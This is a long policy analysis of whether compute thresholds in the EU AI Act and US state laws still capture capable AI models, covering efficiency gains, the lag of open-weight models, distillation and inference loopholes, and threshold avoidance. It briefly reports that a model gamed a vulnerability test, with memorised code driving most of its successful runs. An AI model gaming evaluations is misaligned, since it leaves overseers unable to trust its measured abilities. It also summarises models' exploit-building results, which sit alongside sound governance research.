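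A comparison over a longer period is less sensitive to these accidents. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as much and scores 146. The 20-point gap is larger than the scores' error margins, which are several points. Whatever abilities of GPT-4 justified the threshold, developers can now match them with well under half of 10^25 FLOP.

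Developers could probably reach a given ability with even less compute. Most developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not trying to minimise training compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent ones were trained on about 20 times more data per parameter than a 2022 study found best for a fixed compute budget. Developers do this because a small model with a long training run is cheap to use afterwards. A developer who cared more about staying under a legal compute threshold could train a larger model on less data and accept higher running costs.

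### Gains that grow with scale

A yearly rate also doesn't show how savings differ between large and small training runs. In the formula L = L₀ + a × C^(−b), a better method can lower a, which saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, or raise b, which saves a larger fraction in larger runs. Suppose a new design raises b from 0.045 to 0.05. The compute it needs is then proportional to the 0.9th power of what the old design needed, so the factor by which it reduces compute grows about 1.26 times larger with each tenfold increase in scale, and five times larger between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP. If the design halved the compute for a run the size of Lelapa's InkubaLM, it would cut a frontier model's compute by 90%.

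Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that efficiency gains depend on scale. The largest gain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that gain was greater in larger training runs.

Rates estimated from large models overstate how much the same methods help a small developer training with 10^18 or 10^20 FLOP. Most of the gain goes to developers who already train with 10^24 FLOP or more, which in practice means DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, or a national programme with several hundred good chips. A team in Karnataka with one computer gains less. Small developers who build on another developer's model, as Sarvam did, benefit mainly from that developer's efficiency.

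### Who gains when training becomes cheaper

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. Under the access effect, a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given investment buys more performance, which also benefits the largest investors. DeepSeek's models are a fairly clean example of the performance effect. R1 from May 2025 and V3.2 from that December took nearly the same compute (4.0 and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP), but Epoch AI scores R1 at 142 and V3.2 at 146, with overlapping error ranges.

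Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects together by imagining three groups of developers with constant budgets. The group with the largest budget reaches some new ability, X, first. As methods improve, mid-sized companies reach X, followed by individuals and research collectives. By then the largest investors have moved on to a further ability, Y, so cheaper training spreads each ability without closing the gap between the groups.

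The model rests on simplifications, which the paper discusses. Large developers have in fact raised their spending much faster than others, and they keep some of their methods secret, so their lead could grow. On the other hand, a developer who publishes an AI model's parameters makes its abilities available to everyone at once. Smaller developers also catch up where extra performance stops being useful. For example, computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate system gives its owner little advantage.

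Adding the growth of training runs gives a rough idea of how far behind a cheap model should be. Let s be the factor by which frontier compute grows each year and g the yearly gain in efficiency. If a developer always has 1/R of the leader's compute and the same methods, it trails by

log R ÷ log (s × g) years.

If frontier compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute trails the leader by ten or eleven months when efficiency improves threefold a year. The lag falls to eight or nine months when efficiency improves sixfold a year.

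This assumes that the follower's training runs grow as fast as the leader's, which would soon take them past any fixed threshold. If a developer stays just below 10^25 FLOP, its models can improve only through better methods. Each year, they advance by log g ÷ log (s × g) years' worth of frontier progress. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that is about five months' worth, so the developer falls seven months further behind every year. If it improves sixfold, the developer falls five or six months further behind. Its models still improve each year by as much as if their training compute had grown threefold or sixfold. If frontier runs grow more slowly, the developer falls behind more slowly.

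### How far cheap models trail in practice

The best measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gets a longer lag. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

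p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

Evaluators estimate every model's ability (θ) and every task's difficulty (δ) together, then find when American models had reached the same ability as the model being evaluated. For its overall comparison, CAISI (2026) used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5 had eight months earlier.

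On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, then the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The fitted curve gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of two months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. The choice of benchmarks explains the difference. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, where nearly all models score close to the maximum. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, and developers can't train on private tests.

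Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model lower, level overall with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. It was closer to the frontier in cyber skills, where it matched Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it scored 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

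Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached similar conclusions using different methods, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It tested models on 70 separate cyber tasks and on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open-weight models lagged further behind frontier models on the simulated attack, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios.

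| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | CAISI |
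| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months | The Decoder |

The size of the lag is clearer than whether it is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had shrunk from six to ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's general measure rose from three months to four. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate that the gap could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese laboratories to rent chips abroad and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation.

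Open-weight models can still take a lot of compute to train, though. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it. According to TechInformed, it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, after evaluators had given it access to the network. But K3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which is the European threshold, so its results are not evidence of what a developer can do below that threshold.

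Models more clearly below the threshold trail the leaders by longer than Epoch AI's average. OpenAI's o3 scored higher on Epoch's index than GLM-5, which came out ten months later, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out more than seven months later. GPT-5 came out almost six months before Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly lower. Gaps of six to ten months are close to what the formula gives for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, but the error margins on the scores are wide enough to change these gaps by months.

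### Dangers that don't shrink when the frontier moves

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so regulators can't use a fixed number to identify dangerous models. The fall from GPT-4's compute to DeepSeek's supports her claim that the relationship changes quickly.

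*Bigger Might Not Be Better* (Van der Geest, 2025) adds that serious harm may need very little compute. The Dutch tax agency used a simple risk-scoring algorithm to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm discriminated against minorities and poor families, and the resulting debt claims separated families and drove some people to suicide. This is a good reason to regulate how officials use even simple software. It has less bearing on compute thresholds for general-purpose models, which lawmakers aimed at other harms, such as attacks on infrastructure. A bigger problem for those thresholds is that they will miss dangerous specialised scientific models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, and that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

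Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold is meant to find the newest abilities, not to do what Hooker asks of it. Those abilities appear first in the largest training runs, and better algorithms don't change that because the leading developers use them too. Heim and Pilz make this argument in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, but they claim only that oversight of the largest developers can address the worst risks "at least for a time". They call the interval before others can reproduce an ability the critical period, and want governments to use it to prepare defences.

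The measured lags suggest that the critical period now lasts about half a year for software attacks. GLM-5.3 illustrates what happens when it ends. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests the model built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, but the security company Irregular also found related abilities. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, memorised code contributed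 to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, so scores on such tests may overstate what the model could do with unfamiliar software.

Whether a better model elsewhere reduces these dangers depends on the defence. If companies use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them, a six-month lead helps a lot. But a repair protects only the people who have installed it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A stronger model at Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't protect Firefox users between a fix's publication and its release. Mozilla could shorten that interval by shipping fixes faster, which would help against every attacker. Biology has fewer such remedies. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable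 protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

The reply to Hooker therefore holds for the European standard but not for the American one, because only the European standard is relative to the frontier. A developer who stays below 10^25 FLOP will usually trail the most advanced models, and by more each year if the frontier keeps growing. None of the tests of GLM-5.3 shows that it could contribute to harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic, and AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. But if a model trained with 10^26 operations acquires such an ability, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would allow a 10^25 run to produce the same ability about two years later, and none of the three state laws would cover the developer of that second model.

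## Computing work that the legal count leaves out

The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the main training run, and the legal count can be higher. The legal count can also leave out computation that contributed heavily to the model's abilities, so a model that took a lot of computation to build can end up with a low count. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on the rules for counting computation. Europe's rules are in an annex to the guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025.

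### What the EU adds up

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to "cumulative" computation. Under Recital 111, one of the act's explanatory passages, this includes all activities meant to improve the model's abilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long main run on a large body of text), fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards) and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model). The Commission turned this into a general rule that providers count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and then listed exceptions.

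If the public can't access a synthetic dataset, the developer must count all the compute used to generate it, including the compute for text it later threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to pick the ten. A developer who merges several models, or starts from the parameters of an existing one, must also count the compute used to train those models.

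| Computing work | Part of the count for 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can't access, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merged or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
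| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments from which only people learned | No |
| Tests of the finished model | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Some of the exclusions are minor, such as the recomputation that saved memory in V3's training, but others are large, especially research experiments. Leaving them out makes sense if the law is meant to measure a model and not the laboratory that built it.

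For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission uses a narrower count that includes only computation directly contributing to parameter updates. Generating a lot of training text for a model in a neglected language therefore doesn't bring a small developer any closer to that threshold.

The count also includes a provider's further development of a model after release, because the Commission treats that work as part of the same model. Providers whose estimate falls below 10^25 FLOP must therefore monitor their compute throughout the model's life. GLM-5, at about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would reach the threshold if Z.ai used another 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train it further for GLM-5.2 and later versions.

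The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the act, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission has also said that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. The July 2025 text appears to be current. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary of that summer's changes to the act, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a misprint for 2025. The summary mentions no change to the counting rules.

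### A student and its teacher

Distillation is the exclusion that matters most for cheap models. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Part of the training data is a trillion tokens of private text written by a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Writing text takes about two operations per parameter and token instead of six, because nobody is adjusting the teacher's parameters:

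2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

The student's count is therefore 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold. If the Commission included the teacher's own training, the total would be 5.24 × 10^25, more than five times the threshold.

The other assumptions matter much less. If the trillion tokens came from a public dataset, the count would be 2.0 × 10^24. If the developer had kept only one in ten of the tokens the teacher generated, the teacher would have generated ten trillion, and the count would be 6 × 10^24. The count would reach 10^25 only if the teacher generated 20 trillion tokens, more text than DeepSeek used to train V3.

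A teacher can also help without writing anything. In a common form of distillation, it reads the student's training text and gives, for every position, the probability of each possible next token. These "soft labels" carry more information than the text alone, because they show which other words would have been plausible. The teacher has to process every token, so its share of the work is larger. With P_s active parameters in the student, P_t in the teacher and D tokens, the student's training takes 6 × P_s × D and the teacher's labelling takes 2 × P_t × D, a ratio of

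(2 × P_t × D) ÷ (6 × P_s × D) = P_t ÷ (3 × P_s).

If the student in the example has 30 billion active parameters, soft labels for its whole training run would add about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what its own training took. The Commission's annex has no entry for soft labels, but its general rule implies that they count, since the exclusion covers only the compute used to train the teacher. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also recommends counting this kind of distillation.

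The Commission gave no reason for leaving out the teacher's training, but a good one is that a single teacher can serve hundreds of students, and counting its full compute toward each of them would produce absurd results. A model as small as Lelapa's InkubaLM would pass the systemic-risk threshold because its developers had used a few thousand sentences from a frontier model. Yet students do gain a lot from good teachers. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

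### When a student is the same model as its teacher

Under another passage in the guidelines, the teacher model's compute may count after all. The Commission says a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and it treats everything the same provider does to the model afterwards as development of that one model. It mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends. So if a company distils its own frontier model into a smaller one, the two may legally be a single model.

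Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that distilled and quantised versions carry the compute of the original. That interpretation is surely right for quantisation, which makes a finished model smaller by rounding its parameters, because the rounded parameters are still the original's. The interpretation is harder to reconcile with the exclusion for distillation, which applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model".

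The two passages are consistent if one governs the compute count and the other governs the company's duties. The teacher's training would then add nothing to the student's count, but a student of the company's own frontier model would fall under the duties the company already has for the teacher. This reading works well for a light distillation that starts from the teacher's parameters, but less well for a student that starts from random parameters and has its own pre-training run, because the Commission treats such a run as the start of a new model.

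DeepSeek used distillation to combine its specialist models into DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose main run ended about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short of the threshold. Whether the specialists' training counts could therefore affect whether the model exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek can leave that training out if the specialists are merely teachers, but there is a case for counting it if they are stages of the same model. The compute used to generate the models' private text in this stage counts either way. Since the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, DeepSeek could in good faith have reported a figure above or below the threshold.

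Before the guidelines existed, Harned described a related problem in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. A company could train a teacher with more than 10^25 FLOP, never offer it in Europe, and place only the student on the European market. He also noted that this might not exempt the student from the heavier duties, because the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a), any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models has systemic risk, whatever its compute.

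That answer works better in principle than in practice. The Commission has said that until it adopts further criteria, only the compute rules oblige a provider to notify it. A provider whose distilled student model reached the frontier with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have the heavier duties but no obligation to notify the Commission, which would have to discover the model's abilities itself.

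### When the teacher belongs to another company

Even the Commission's broad idea of a model covers only work by the provider or on the provider's behalf. If a laboratory trains a student model on the outputs of another company's model, the count excludes the compute used to train the other company's model on any reading. A separate rule covers people who change someone else's model. They normally become its provider only if they use more than a third of its original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A student with entirely new parameters isn't obviously a changed version of its teacher, even if it learned to answer in the same way.

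A buyer of a million answers from a teacher model must include the compute that produced them in its own count if the answers aren't public, even though the seller's chips did the work. The buyer can only estimate this compute roughly, because the calculation requires the teacher's number of active parameters, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish.

American companies say that Chinese laboratories have done this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers as training material. The accusation rests on Anthropic's own account records. DeepSeek faced similar suspicions in 2025 about its use of OpenAI's models. It told the reviewers of its R1 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by those models, but conceded that its web data would have included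 some text from other companies' AI.

Even if the accusations are entirely true, the legal count hardly changes. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each, from a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, would add 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Text that other people had already posted on the web would add nothing. Such answers could still save the student far more compute than it took to generate them, because a good worked solution teaches it something it might otherwise have found only after many failed attempts.

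### The American count

California's SB 53 has a shorter definition, which doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. Its threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. New York's distillation clause, since dropped, applied to models distilled from frontier models. It would not have covered the student in the example, because its teacher took only 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

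These omissions make little practical difference to a developer short of chips. Adding the teacher's entire training to the student's count still gives only about half of the American threshold. In the United States, a stricter count would matter mainly for students of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 also covered models that a developer made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, to fine-tune a model that was already covered. It classified copies with less fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software, separately as derivatives.

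### What correcting the gaps would do

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify four techniques that can raise a model's abilities without raising its compute count enough to reflect the gain. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines and while President Biden's order was still in force, and the law has since addressed some of these techniques.

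Legislators and the Commission have largely settled how to count fine-tuning. Biden's order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4%. Under that rule, a developer could have taken a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 10%, and passed 10^26 without the extra compute counting. The rules now in force in Europe and California are stricter, since they count fine-tuning of any size.

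Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold from model reuse, which includes distillation and two related ways of using an old model to speed up the training of a new one. In the example, multiplying the student's 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP by ten gives 2.4 × 10^25, well above the European threshold. Multiplying by four gives 9.6 × 10^24, just below it. Whether the student counts as above the threshold would therefore depend on a multiplier that varies with the teacher, the data and the engineers' skill.

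Model expansion means training a small model, adding parameters to it and continuing. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76% compared with training the large model from scratch. If the saving is a fraction s, a total of C does the work of

C ÷ (1 − s).

Training an expanded model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total would be equivalent to a conventional run of 5 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts the original small model's training, because the developer reuses its parameters, but does not add the compute saved by expanding that model.

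The fourth technique is to give a model far more inference compute, the computation it uses for each answer. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, increasing inference compute 100,000 to a million times can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. The estimates are good evidence that the count misses something, but weak grounds for telling a particular developer that its 2 × 10^24 FLOP are really 2 × 10^25. A developer could also challenge such a figure more easily than a simple sum of operations.

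Counting more compute can also overstate a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues point out that when a developer merges two independently trained models, the merged model's abilities don't increase in proportion to the combined compute. A rule that always adds the compute of both models would then discourage a useful technique.

### Why a longer list doesn't settle it

Epoch AI doubts that adding the missing work to the legal count would be enough. In an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, it describes three problems with using total training compute as a sign of ability.

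Some operations improve a model more than others. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On difficult competition mathematics, it scored 95% compared with 50%. Epoch AI thinks the extra reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Training didn't produce the whole gain, because o1 also had more time to reason about each question. It also isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

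DeepSeek's experiment with R1-Zero is cleaner evidence because it compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Every law now in force counts an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pre-training. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, or between 250-fold and 10,000-fold a year, which is possible only while the starting amount is small.

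The legal count can also miss computation outside the training run. Epoch AI gives the example of Microsoft's phi-4, a small model whose developers used GPT-4o to write much of its training material. Generating this text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. In Europe, such work counts if the data stays private. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The Commission's general rule probably covers that too, though creating environments is very different from generating 100 samples and keeping ten.

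The European count excludes reward models, even though they can matter a great deal. OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a "universal verifier", a system for judging answers. A developer could use a lot of compute on such a verifier and much less on the model it helps train, and only the compute used on the model would count.

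The last problem Epoch AI identifies is that software built around a model adds abilities without further training, as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code does for Claude. A European company that builds such a product around a cheap foreign model may substantially improve the model's abilities without changing its legal compute count.

Epoch AI still considers training compute useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. Its public estimates leave out synthetic data generation, so its figures for models such as Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 may be lower than the counts the Commission would want.

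Erben and colleagues would handle new methods by counting everything unless an exclusion applies. A computation would count if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. To limit paperwork, developers could leave operations out of their detailed records if those operations together make up less than 20% of the total. In the worked example, the teacher's private text accounts for 17% of the count, so a developer could leave it out even though the Commission wants it included. Erben and colleagues also warn that every fixed definition gives developers a reason to favour methods that fall outside it.

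### Computation after training

In Europe, the legal count includes the inference that a developer uses to create private training data, but not the inference that users pay for after release. Ansari finds that the AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging rules all leave out this later inference because they base their obligations on training compute alone.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the whole approach. A model can use additional inference compute by reasoning for longer, or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. He offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten:

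effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × extra orders of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference then comes out at 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. That is roughly the level of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which would exceed every threshold in force.

The 0.7 is a midpoint, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 0.5, the model performs as if its training had taken 10^26 FLOP, and at 1, as if it had taken 10^28. Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent confirmation, because Ord's range relies partly on earlier work that Villalobos co-wrote.

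The formula also leaves out some limits. Many methods reach a plateau, after which more computation brings no improvement until researchers find a better way to use it. Ord expected developers to keep raising these limits, and noted that OpenAI had already shown that o3 could make productive use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest on tasks that have many steps and those where a computer can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming.

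Ord wrote when reports from the leading laboratories suggested that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains. Training runs have kept growing since then, but his argument about thresholds still applies as long as a model below the threshold can get much better when someone uses more computing power to run it.

Developers can also run a model at length, then train it to produce similar results with less computing. DeepMind trained its Go-playing program, AlphaGo Zero, this way. A network suggested promising moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look further ahead. Training then taught the network to predict the moves the search would choose, and each repetition made the network stronger. A developer could similarly let a language model work on problems for hours, keep the correct solutions and train the next version on them. The EU counts the computing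 used to generate those solutions, including the failed attempts, if they stay private, so its rule covers this method better than it covers long inference by users.

Ord sees a serious difficulty with counting inference compute toward the threshold. Existing laws classify the model itself, whereas a combined count would depend on what each user does with it. The same model could fall below the threshold on a student's laptop and above it in a bank's data centre, and the developer of an open-weight model would have no way to know which applied.

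He suggests instead that a law could have two tiers. It would cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose later training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. He concedes that this is more complicated and draws fewer clear lines. Since he wrote, training models to reason at length, which was new in 2024, has become routine at the leading laboratories, so the lower tier would work almost like an ordinary threshold of 10^24 FLOP. It would cover DeepSeek's R1 and probably most of the efficient Chinese models of the past two years.

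### Who can pay for longer answers

A developer that can afford to train a model may not be able to afford the inference needed to get the most out of it. A laboratory with few chips may train a model cheaply and test it only with short answers. A company in a richer country can then run the same model for much longer. If the law relies on the developer's tests, it may rest on an underestimate of what the model can do for its best-funded users.

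At DeepSeek V4's listed price of $0.87 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs less than a tenth of a cent. Using 10,000 times as many tokens, spread over many attempts, raises the cost to $8.70. A company with one valuable question can easily afford that, but a public health service that answers 100,000 questions a day would see its daily bill rise from $87 to $870,000.

Ord observed this kind of inequality at OpenAI, which charged ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference compute. He also concluded that an open-weight model that needs an enormous amount of inference compute to do something dangerous is less risky to publish than one with the same ability built in, because each user has to pay for that compute with every use.

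The reassurance is weaker for cyberattacks than for most other dangers. Repeated attempts help most with tasks like these, where an attacker may need only one success and a computer can check whether an attempt has worked. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, a sum that many criminals could raise. Repeated attempts help less with advice on making a biological weapon, because an unskilled user would need a laboratory to tell which of 10,000 answers is correct.

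Cloud companies could watch for customers who buy unusual amounts of inference. Ansari describes proposals to extend customer identity checks from training to inference, though the large number of small, automated requests makes this harder than checking who has rented thousands of chips for a training run. Such checks would also miss anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines.

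## Whether staying below a threshold is evasion

A developer who trains a student model on answers from another company's model can truthfully report a low compute count. That may be avoidance rather than evasion. Tax lawyers use "avoidance" for arranging one's affairs so that less tax is due, and "evasion" for hiding tax that is due. Compute thresholds need the same distinction, and a third category for developers who would have stayed below the threshold whatever the law said. If capable models are below the threshold for that reason or through avoidance, lawmakers have to change the rule. If developers evade it, the rule may be fine and regulators have to enforce it.

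### Falling below, avoiding and evading

SK Telecom's A.X K2 fell below the threshold because the company didn't have enough chips and time to reach 10^25 FLOP at any speed that large training runs achieve in practice.

No developer is publicly known to have avoided a compute threshold on purpose, so this example is hypothetical. A company plans to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. After its lawyers explain the obligations that apply above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the company stops at 16 trillion tokens, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, although its chips are free for another month. This is lawful because the AI Act doesn't require anyone to train a model for longer.

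The company would be evading the threshold if it trained on all 20 trillion tokens and told nobody, or recorded 16 trillion in its files. An honest mistake, such as forgetting to count discarded synthetic data, would breach the same duty to notify.

European law also treats the cases differently. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that should have notified the Commission but didn't can be fined, and its extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold because of its abilities, the duties start only when the provider is told of the decision.

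| Situation | True count | Lawful? | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling below | Under the line | Yes | A cluster too small, or a deadline too short, to reach the line |
| Avoidance | Under the line | Yes | Plans for a larger run, dropped after legal advice; spare chips, or chips moved to work that doesn't count |
| Evasion | Over the line | No | Chip logs, power bills or cloud invoices that don't fit the reported figure |

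Real cases are harder to classify than those in the table, because a laboratory with "no more compute" can often get more by running the same chips for longer. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 used 2,048 chips for about 54 days. The same chips would have reached 10^25 FLOP in about 165 days. A laboratory that stops after eight weeks may want to release its model before a rival does, need the chips for its next experiment, or want to stay under a legal threshold. DeepSeek published V3 in 2024, before the European duties applied, so it is unlikely to have stopped for legal reasons. For a model released today, only the company's internal plans could show why it stopped training.

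Outsiders can check part of the compute count for an open-weight model. They can work out the number of active parameters from the published files, but not how many tokens the developer used. A developer who wanted to lie about the model's compute would find it easiest to misstate the token count.

### Whether cutting compute also cuts the danger

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent. They reason that if the architecture and training algorithm are held fixed, a model's ability depends on its compute. A developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold therefore gets a less able model, which is also less risky because the risk comes from the model's ability. Better algorithms do let developers reach the same ability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler call this "natural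 progress" rather than circumvention. They contrast compute with benchmark scores, which a developer might lower on purpose while leaving the model's real abilities mostly unchanged.

The link between compute and ability is well supported, but the effect is small near the line. In the scaling formula, the error above L₀ is proportional to C^(−b). With b at 0.05, an illustrative value, the invented company's cut raises that error by a factor of

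(1.2 × 10^25 ÷ 9.6 × 10^24)^0.05 ≈ 1.011,

or about 1%. For this the company sheds all of the systemic-risk duties. Coming down from 10^26 to 10^25 would raise the error by 12%, a sacrifice that a company competing at the frontier would notice. So the argument works for developers far above a threshold and hardly at all for those just above it.

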